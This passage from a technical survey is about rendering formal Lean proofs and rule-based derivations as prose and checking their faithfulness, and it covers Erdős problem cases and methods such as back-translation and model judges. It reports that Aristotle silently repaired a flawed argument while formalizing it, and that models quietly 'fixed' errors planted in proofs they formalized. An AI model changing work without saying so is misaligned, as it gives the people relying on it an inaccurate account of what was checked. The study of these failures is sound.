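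Two graduate students rated the advice on 21 faulty proofs from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had written it. Suggested next steps scored 3.7 for accuracy when the model started from a checked step, and 2.8 when the same model saw only the student's proof. The higher score still leaves room for many mistakes. Accuracy in identifying the student's error scored 3.4 in both cases. The test included only proofs that the system had already translated correctly into Lean.

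Patel and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the same texts. Contrary to the human raters, it scored the model without Lean slightly higher on almost every measure, and the researchers discarded its scores. Newer judges may well be better, but this result is a reason not to assume that a second model will catch the first one's errors.

*Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning*, by Mehta, Lu and colleagues, presents a 2026 version that shows the student's own proof on the left and an English rendering of each Lean step on the right, so that users can see how the system has interpreted the proof without reading code. This works only if the rendering is literal. For example, a student might write "x is positive", which the system mistranslates as 0 ≤ x. If the informalizer then turns this back into "x is positive" because that sounds natural, the student will think Lean has checked the original claim.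 A template would print "x is at least 0", and the student could notice the mistake.

### Checked proofs that reached mathematicians as prose

In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) translates an AI-generated Lean proof into ordinary mathematics. The proof solves one of the many problems Paul Erdős left unsolved, and Sothanaphan describes the problem as the first of them regarded as fully solved by an AI system working autonomously. Kevin Barreto operated the system, which combined OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle, Harmonic's program for writing Lean proofs.

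The problem is to determine how large the gap k = a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × k!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. By the theorem, for any positive constants C₁ < C₂, infinitely many examples have a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The condition then becomes that one *binomial coefficient*, the number of ways to choose k things from m + k, divides another, the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides the second number equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. For example, 7 is 111 in base 2, and adding it to itself takes three carries. The number of ways to choose 7 things from 14 is 3,432, or 8 × 429, which has exactly three factors of 2.

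The proof shows that some m between M and 2M produces many carries for every small prime, while none of the next k numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. It does this by counting the values of m that fail and showing that there are fewer of them than candidates.

Lean checks that the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms, but it can't check whether the theorem answers Erdős's question. Without further restrictions, the gap can be made enormous by choosing very large a and b. The theorem rules this out by requiring a and b to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, where ε is a fixed number below ½. The write-up explains why the theorem includes this condition, and mathematicians have to judge whether it captures what Erdős meant.

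The check doesn't cover the prose argument either, which differs from the Lean proof in places. The Lean file uses a lemma about the proportion of numbers with certain remainders, while the prose works directly with the count from which that lemma follows. The difference is harmless, and Sothanaphan still states the lemma and notes that the Lean file uses it, so readers can see what the checked proof relied on. The write-up also adds material that no derivation would contain, including related work by Erdős and Carl Pomerance and Terence Tao's observation that the argument allows much larger gaps. The added explanation seems to have been useful, since modified versions of the argument later solved two more Erdős problems.

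*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a case in which the prose proof and the checked proof differed. ChatGPT drafted a proof that required a function φ to be injective, and Aristotle then produced a complete Lean proof. The researchers later noticed that ChatGPT's φ was not injective, which puzzled them because Lean had accepted the proof. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had used a different φ that worked, and they put that version into the paper.

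Until then, they had an incorrect draft and a correct Lean proof of the same theorem. Aristotle had produced the Lean proof from the draft and silently repaired the argument on the way, so the draft was never a rendering of the Lean proof. Jana and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, FaithformBench, which found that such corrections are common.

That case is relevant to a much larger release of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, which OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, grouped into 372 families of related results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that many of the proofs come with Lean versions. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version may contain problems. The same article reports that people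 edited one manuscript, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable.

Corrections began within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in a proof. OpenAI also revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version at that point.

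Techno-Science describes the Lean versions as transcriptions of proofs in the manuscripts, so the translation went from prose to Lean, the reverse of Problem 728. A successful check shows that the formal theorem is true, and makes it likely that the manuscript's theorem is too, if somebody has compared the two. It doesn't show that the manuscript's argument is sound, since the argument may have been repaired in transcription. For the other 58 per cent, readers have only the prose.

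Press reports disagree about whether outside experts have vouched for the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes them as confirmed by the panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel has not endorsed them. Engadget also writes that mathematicians still need to assess the results, so its "confirmed" probably means less than it seems to.

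### Rules or models

Jana and colleagues, citing papers from 2022 and 2023, hold that language models translate formal mathematics into prose far more reliably than prose into formal mathematics. They argue that formal statements list every assumption and formal proofs cite their facts by name, so the writer has nothing to guess, whereas someone formalizing a text has to guess what its author left unsaid. In their view, informalization therefore fails mostly through omission or "paraphrase drift", and a judge can catch both by comparing the two versions.

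This argument is convincing for theorem statements, and the results on the Mizar theorems fit it. It is weaker for proofs, because Lean proofs often don't name the facts they use. The tactic `positivity` names a procedure, so where the proof of Heron's formula used it, the model writing up the proof had no stated reason to render and made one up. Other tactics hide much more. Patel and colleagues excluded proofs that use `simp` from their dataset, partly because a single call can finish a complicated goal. A model could look up the missing facts in the detailed proof that Lean builds from the tactics, much as Holland-Minkley's generator inspected the primitive steps in Nuprl. Otherwise it has to report the procedure or supply its own reason.

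The measurements by Hattrori and colleagues don't quite fit the claim about errors either. When the model wrote freely, it left out necessary information in about 19 per cent of steps but added superfluous content in about 24 per cent. Whole proofs written in one pass sometimes contained new reasoning. However, they used a small model from April 2025, and Opus 4.8 would probably make fewer errors of every kind.

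Ranta defends rule-based rendering against three objections from a 2024 paper by Jiang, Li and Jamnik: that its texts are rigid, that the systems are hard to build, and that every formal language needs its own system. Informath is meant to answer all three by offering many wordings for each statement, using phrase lists, and using Dedukti as a common format. Hattrori and colleagues' experience gives some support to the second objection, since they found it extremely time-consuming to write templates and examples for everything a Lean tactic can do.

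Ranta's evidence is mainly examples and the fact that the rules cover all of Dedukti. He tests the rules on part of a well-known list of 100 theorems and reports a trial on a textbook about homotopy type theory, a modern approach to the foundations of mathematics. In that trial, the automatic translation from Agda into Dedukti produced code so bloated that somebody had to do the conversion by hand. None of this measures how often readers misunderstand the sentences, and it provides little evidence about proofs, which Informath barely handles yet.

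The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Ranta accepts that models are better suited to formalizing. In his proposal, a language model turns a mathematician's question into formal language and searches for a proof, a proof checker verifies the proof, and a rule-based program translates the theorem and proof back into ordinary language. The mathematician can then see whether the model understood the question without relying on a second model to describe what the first one did. This is a strong reason to use rules for the theorem statement, where a small change in wording can turn a true theorem into a false one.

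For proofs, the results from Hattrori and colleagues favour combining templates with a model, since templates raised the share of correct steps from 54 to 89 per cent but a model still had to condense the steps. Ranta suggests a safer role for models in informalization, choosing among wordings that the rules have produced. For proofs, a model could similarly decide which steps to merge or leave out while rules supply all the sentences. In Dana's case, such a system could not write that a closed clinic issues no prescriptions, because nothing in the derivation would produce that sentence. It could still leave out A1, since the model would choose what to omit.

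## Checking a text against the derivation

Even a system that takes every sentence from a template can leave out A1, so somebody has to check the finished text. The usual method is to ask people to read it, and most of the reader experiments described earlier asked how easy, clear or convincing a text was. These ratings don't show whether a text is faithful, because a reader who sees only the text can't tell what is missing from it. Someone who reads the text about Dana without A1 can confirm that each sentence leads to the next, but can't tell that the program looked for an on-call entry and found none.

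Showing readers more material can raise their confidence without improving the result. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on finding discrepancies between the language versions of farm machinery manuals, cites a study of 52 machine translation users in which seeing their text translated back made them more confident but did not improve their translations.

### Counting premises and links

To judge faithfulness, somebody has to compare the text with the derivation. For a small case, two fractions are enough. They are a simple measure devised for this reference, not an established one:

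```
premise recall  =  premises of the derivation that the text states
                   -------------------------------------------------
                   all premises of the derivation

link precision  =  stated links that follow a path in the derivation
                   -------------------------------------------------
                   all links that the text states
```

Dana's derivation has five premises: F1, F2, R1, A1 and R2. A link is a claim that one or more statements support another, usually marked by "so", "because" or "therefore". It follows a path if the arrows in the graph lead from the supported statement back to every statement offered in support, directly or through other steps. Here is a short text to measure:

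> Dana works at the clinic, which is closed on 17 May, so Dana may not sign prescriptions.

The text states F1 and F2 but leaves out R1, A1 and R2, so its premise recall is 2/5. Its only link ties the ban on signing to F1 and F2. In the graph, arrows lead from S2 to S1 and from there to both facts, so the link follows a path and the link precision is 1, even though the text omits the exception for staff on call.

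The next text has the opposite fault:

> Dana works at the clinic, which is closed on 17 May. Staff of a closed clinic are off duty that day unless on call, and Dana is not recorded as being on call. Nobody off duty may sign prescriptions, so, as far as the record shows, Dana must not sign any that day. Dana is therefore off duty.

The text includes all five premises, but its "therefore" presents S1 as following from S2, when the derivation infers S2 from S1. A reader who believed the text would think that lifting the ban on signing puts Dana back on duty.

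| Text | Premise recall | Link precision |
|---|---|---|
| The short text | 2/5 = 0.4 | 1/1 = 1 |
| All premises, with the reversed "therefore" | 5/5 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| The argument from Dana's leave | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0/1 = 0 |
| The faithful text | 5/5 = 1 | 2/2 = 1 |

A proof checker would accept the argument from Dana's leave, but the argument scores badly because it shares only R2 with the program's derivation and its single link starts partly from facts the program never used.

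In the fractions, leaving out F1 counts the same as leaving out A1, although Dana's manager loses nothing without F1, so a checker should name the missing premises as well as count them. Neither fraction covers the conclusion or its strength. The short text also turns a one-day ban into a standing one, and no score in its row reflects this. The checker also has to judge whether a sentence states a premise. "Staff are off duty when their clinic is closed" resembles R1 but lacks the exception, and a lenient checker might count it.

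Recent research has tested checks of this kind on a much larger scale. Nearly all of it checks translations in the opposite direction, from prose to formal proof, because researchers want to put existing mathematics into Lean and need to know whether the formal version matches the original. Some of the methods carry over to renderings, but the measured success rates may not.

### Tying each sentence to a step

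A program that writes a text from a derivation can store the labels of the nodes each sentence came from. A short script can then list the sentences with no node, which may be inventions, and the premises with no sentence, which may be harmful omissions. Cyc's drill-down display uses a similar link between steps and English, but leaves the comparison to the reader.

The script compares only labels, so it passes "Dana is not on call" under the label A1, even though the sentence is stronger than A1. A language model that writes both the text and the labels can also attach a sentence to a node that doesn't support it.

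Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, have worked out such a tie in detail, starting from prose. Their system, Pistis, splits the proofs in the first three books of Euclid's *Elements* into short segments and gives each segment its own step in a Lean proof. They list five conditions that a faithful formal proof has to meet:

| Condition | Requirement | Checked by |
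|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The segments, in order, make up the whole prose proof | Script |
| Atomicity | Each segment makes one assertion, possibly with assumptions | Expert |
| Atomic faithfulness | The formal versions of the assertion and its assumptions match the words | Expert |
| Order | The formal assertions follow the order of the prose | Script |
| Citation | Any proposition a segment cites appears earlier in the formal proof | Script |

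Lean then checks that the proof is valid. Mao and colleagues describe the conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and a person still has to check the two that concern meaning.

Fourteen researchers and students who knew Lean compared Pistis with an earlier formalization of Book I of Euclid's *Elements*. They saw Euclid's text next to both formal proofs, without knowing which system had produced which. On average, they rated Pistis 4.52 for fidelity to the individual steps and the earlier version 3.68. These ratings bear on faithfulness because the reviewers could check each formal proof against the text.

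Segment-by-segment matching also exposed faults in the prose. Mao and colleagues marked 52 gaps and errors across 92 propositions. Two were wrong citations in the English translation. One proof cuts a line in half but cites the proposition about halving an angle.

The conditions have a different effect on a rendering, because the derivation comes first and the text has to match it. Euclid omits steps that Lean needs, so Pistis allows the formal proof to contain extra steps between the matched ones. For a rendering, this allowance lets the text skip any part of the derivation. The short text about Dana would meet all five conditions if its conclusion included the date, since its two assumptions match F1 and F2, its one assertion matches S2, and it cites nothing. A checker of renderings must also require a sentence for every premise, unless somebody has decided that the readers already know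 it. It should relax the condition on order, since a text may put its conclusion first.

### A language that a program can read back

Experts have to judge meaning because ordinary English has no reliable parser. A *controlled language* avoids the problem. It is a restricted form of a natural language, with a fixed vocabulary and a small grammar, in which every sentence has exactly one reading. The generator writes in this language, a parser turns each sentence into a formula, and a program compares that formula with the stored one. *Specifying and Verbalising Answer Set Programs in Controlled Natural Language*, mentioned earlier for its way of merging statements, uses one for logic programs. In such a language R2 might read:

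> If a person is off duty on a day then the person must not sign a prescription on that day.

The parser would return the original formula with its two variables. If the generator had rendered R1 without the on-call condition, the parser would return a strict rule, and the comparison would fail. A controlled language also excludes the ambiguous sentences that Ranta's requirement for Informath could allow.

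Parsing the text cannot ensure that readers understand it correctly. The grammar may define "or" to include both alternatives, but readers have not studied the grammar. The earlier sentence about Robin countersigning Dana's prescriptions would parse correctly and still mislead the inspector. Parsing also misses omissions, because it only checks sentences that are present.

The parser and the generator usually also share a list of phrases. If an entry is wrong, the comparison still succeeds, because the parser turns the generator's false sentence back into the right formula.

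### Translating the text back

For free prose, a language model can take the parser's place. *Back-translation* turns a rendering back into formal language so that a program can compare the result with the original. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) built a chain that translates a legal rule into a formula, the formula into English, and that English into a second formula. The last two translations are the check that a rendering needs.

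A solver then searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent. If a text rendered R2 as "Nobody may sign prescriptions", the solver would find a situation in which somebody on duty signs one, which R2 allows and the new rule forbids.

Amrollahi and colleagues ran the chain on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45 and 67 per cent of the rules passed the equivalence check, depending on the model and the code. The system then asked a model which translation had gone wrong and repeated the chain from there, up to three times. This raised the share to between 79 and 86 per cent, and to as much as 95 per cent when Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's mistakes.

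A failed comparison is weak evidence of an error in the English text. In Claude's runs, the diagnosis attributed the failure to the final translation back into formal language in 55 to 60 per cent of cases and to the English in only 8 to 21 per cent. These percentages are rough, since a human annotator agreed with the diagnosis in only 7 of 11 cases, but many failed comparisons would probably involve texts with nothing wrong.

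A successful comparison also doesn't guarantee that the English preserves the rule's meaning. In a separate test, a small model compared each original rule with its English reconstruction and classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for about 16 per cent of the rules that had passed and 29 per cent of those that had failed. The small model makes mistakes too, particularly on legal text, but the English had probably changed the meaning of some of the rules that passed.

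Rules with exceptions were among the hardest. In a typical failure, the exception became a positive rule in English, and the return translation encoded the opposite of the original. For R1, this might produce "Staff on call are on duty when the clinic is closed", which R1 does not imply.

#### When two translators share an error

The round trip fails as a check when both translators make matching errors. Amrollahi and colleagues describe a first translation that silently drops a condition and a last one that repeats the omission, so the two formulas agree but are both wrong. A rendering avoids this problem because it starts from the true formula. But a distorted text can still pass if the translation back into a formula undoes the distortion.

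Language models are prone to this. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed a value, a symbol or a step in prose proofs and had seven models formalize them. A careful translator would have kept the change, but the models mostly did not. If a rendering of R2 read "Nobody on duty may sign prescriptions", a back-translator might likewise write "off duty" because that makes more sense.

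In *ITPEval* (2026), a benchmark for translation between proof assistants, some English renderings may also have described the intended theorem instead of the faulty code. The benchmark translates prose into formal code, back into prose, and then into code again. With Lean, 56 of 493 final versions passed an automatic check, and in 20 of these cases the first version had not passed. The same problem was known earlier in machine translation. *INVAR-Agri* cites early work in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" was translated back perfectly.

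The two translators can also share a misunderstanding. Suppose the writer renders A1 as "Dana is not on call" and the back-translator, following the same convention, treats "not on call" as "no on-call entry". The result is A1 again, so the comparison succeeds, but the reader still believes that somebody established where Dana would be on 17 May.

### Comparing what follows from each version

Another way to compare two statements is to compare their consequences. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) does this with a method called *bidirectional provability fingerprinting*. A model reads a theorem in prose, writes test statements, or *probes*, and predicts how each should relate to the theorem. Lean then tries to prove each probe from the formal version, and the formal version from each probe. Results that don't match the predictions count against the formal version.

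The test has to run in both directions. Everything that follows from R2 also follows from the stronger "Nobody may sign prescriptions", so testing only R2's consequences would not distinguish the two rules. The difference appears when one tries to derive the stronger rule from R2 and fails.

To aim the probes, the program damages the theorem in a known way, for example by dropping a condition, and asks the model for probes that separate the damaged version from the original. Mohammad and Sheikh tested the method on pairs of prose and Lean statements, many of them damaged on purpose. With each method set to raise false alarms on about 3 per cent of the sound pairs, they caught these shares of the damaged ones:

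| Method | All damage | Dropped conditions | Changed types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 58.9% | 61% | 40% |
| Language model as judge | 63.3% | 67% | 42% |
| Fingerprinting with aimed probes | 89.6% | 93% | 66% |

A changed type means, for instance, that a variable ranges over whole numbers when it should range over all real numbers.

The comparison is biased towards fingerprinting because the probes target the same kinds of damage that the researchers used to build the test set. A set of 384 translations by a language model is a fairer test. On that set, fingerprinting had a chance-corrected agreement with experts of 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the model judge and 0.81 between the experts. The work is a workshop paper, and its abstract gives 2,183 pairs, but its breakdown by subject adds up to 2,132.

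Its definition of faithfulness has a deeper problem. A formal statement counts as faithful if Lean's library can prove it equivalent to an accepted formalization. But any two theorems that the library can prove are equivalent in this sense, because a provable statement follows from anything. One of Mohammad and Sheikh's examples is the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded one) reaches a maximum. Swapping two quantifiers turns this into the trivial statement that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large, namely the same point. Both statements are provable, so the definition treats them as equivalent. The method can tell them apart in practice because Lean gets only 30 seconds per question and seldom proves a hard probe from scratch. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger provers to remove most false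 alarms, but with those provers the method could also miss more real errors.

*SemantEq* (2026) defines a narrower relation, under which two statements match only if each can be reached from the other by a chain of permitted small steps, such as rearrangement or a change of variables. The clinic's rules are not theorems, so the program can safely compare R2 with its back-translation as long as it ignores the rest of the record. If it took the whole record as background, it would count "The clinic is closed on 17 May" and "Dana must not sign on 17 May" as equivalent, since both follow from the record.

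For renderings, probes could be most useful as questions for readers. Whether a text distorts depends on what readers take from it, and a question with a known answer measures this directly. For the short text about Dana, the questions might be as follows, with guesses at the readers' answers:

| Question | Answer from the derivation | Likely answer from the short text |
|---|---|---|
| Would the ban lapse if Dana turned out to be on call? | Yes, unless another rule applied | No |
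| Does the argument also cover a colleague on call? | No | Yes |
| Does it ban Dana from signing on 18 May? | No | Yes |

Readers who rate the text as clear could still get all three wrong.

### A second model as judge

The easiest check is to show a language model the text and the formula and ask whether they match, as Jana and colleagues did in their writer-and-judge loop. The main weakness is that a model that has just read one version tends to read its meaning into the other. To address this, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, use one model to put the formal statement into plain English without seeing the prose it should match. Another model then compares the two English texts without seeing the formal statement.

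They tested this on 3,234 pairs in four formal languages. Their score averages the share of matching pairs that the judge accepts and the share of mismatched pairs that it rejects. In Lean, the separated method scored 87.9 per cent, against 79.7 for a single model that saw both sides, and the gains in the other languages were similar. Letting the first model see the prose lowered the score by up to 3 points. The benefit shrank with better judges and vanished for the strongest one tested. In Lean, the separated method caught fewer mismatches than a single judge with a list of harmless rewordings, 88.4 per cent against 95.9, which matters when checking for distortions.

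This method applies almost unchanged, with the rendering in place of the prose. A model that has not seen the rendering writes a literal version from the formula for comparison.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how well model judges agree with people. A GPT-5.2 agent translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2 per cent of the translations as well-formed, but only 57.7 per cent of the full set also satisfied two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three human reviewers examined all 67 translations that Lean accepted and the judges rejected, and a majority agreed that 54 were wrong. On a random sample of another system's work, the judges matched the human majority in 54 of 59 cases.

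Human judgement is also imperfect. In that sample, pairs of reviewers agreed with each other 76 to 91 per cent of the time. In two other cases the majority approved translations that later checks in Lean showed to be wrong. Both people and models disagreed about one of the agent's statements, a translation of the theorem that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions, and the formal statement is false. Gemini gave the translation 10 out of 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while the human scores were 10, 5 and 2. Rendering that Lean statement as "closed under inverses" would be correct word for word but would mislead readers who don't know the convention.

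A judge also becomes less useful as the texts improve. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of correct ones that it rejects. Then:

```
share of rejections that are real errors  =      e(1 − m)

--------------------

e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f
```

Suppose a judge accepts 10 per cent of wrong translations and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones. If 30 per cent of the translations are wrong, 79 per cent of its rejections are justified. If only 1 per cent are wrong, then out of 1,000 translations it rejects 9 of the 10 wrong ones and 99 of the 990 correct ones, so only 8 per cent of its rejections are justified. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-5.2 judged two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Two other models reviewed GPT-5.2's 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors, although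 one of the reviewers, Opus 5.5, was partly judging its own work. Rejections would also be mostly false alarms for a mature rule-based generator that seldom makes mistakes.

### Equivalent statements, different proofs

All the equivalence checks compare statements, so they can't distinguish different proofs of the same theorem. Euclid's Proposition I-6 states that if two angles of a triangle are equal, the sides opposite them are equal. Euclid supposes that the side AB is longer than AC, cuts off from AB a piece DB equal to AC, and shows that the smaller triangle DBC equals the larger triangle ACB, which is absurd. Mao and colleagues also print a Lean proof that places a mirror image of the triangle on top of it and reads off the result. Lean accepts both proofs and treats them as interchangeable. Comparing theorems would therefore show a perfect match between a rendering of Euclid's argument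 and the mirror proof. Dana's leave is the same kind of case, since the conclusion is correct but the argument isn't the program's.

Checking the argument requires comparing the links between steps. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2026) has a model draw a dependency graph of a prose proof, then formalizes each step as a separate lemma that may use only the premises the graph assigns to it. Without this restriction, a prover can take shortcuts that change the argument. One of the paper's prose proofs shows that the square of an odd number n = 2k + 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by 8. It argues that k(k + 1) is even and concludes that k(k + 1) = 2m for some whole number m. When the system could use any earlier step, every step it produced was valid, but it proved this equation from n = 2k + 1 without using the fact that k(k + 1) is even.

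To score such translations, Cabral and colleagues average over the n steps of a proof:

```
ProofScore  =  (1/n) × Σ  f_i · c_i · I_i
```

Here f_i is a score from 0 to 1 for how well formal step i matches its sentence, and c_i is 1 if Lean accepts the step and 0 otherwise. I_i is 1 if the step's premises match one of the accepted sets and 0 otherwise. Several sets can be acceptable because people divide proofs into larger or smaller steps.

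The method that enforces a graph drawn from the prose proof scored 0.545 on 184 undergraduate problems. Translating the whole proof at once scored 0.279, and an existing step-by-step method scored 0.046. Lean accepted complete proofs more often from the whole-proof method than from the graph method, 57 per cent against 38, so acceptance alone would have ranked these two methods the other way round. Part of the graph method's lead comes from the scoring, however, because it automatically receives I_i = 1 for every step, even where the model misread the prose when drawing the graph. The version without the graph restriction, which did not receive these points automatically, scored 0.417.

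A rendering is easier to check this way because the derivation supplies an exact graph, so only the text's graph needs interpretation. In the short text about Dana, the only inferred statement is S2, with F1 and F2 as its stated premises. The derivation allows either S1 and R2 or, if the two steps are merged, all five premises. The short text matches neither set, so I is 0 and the text scores 0, although its link precision was 1. The manager's text without F1 would also score 0 unless someone added a set without F1. Whoever writes the list of accepted sets therefore decides which omissions are harmless, and can do so before seeing any text.
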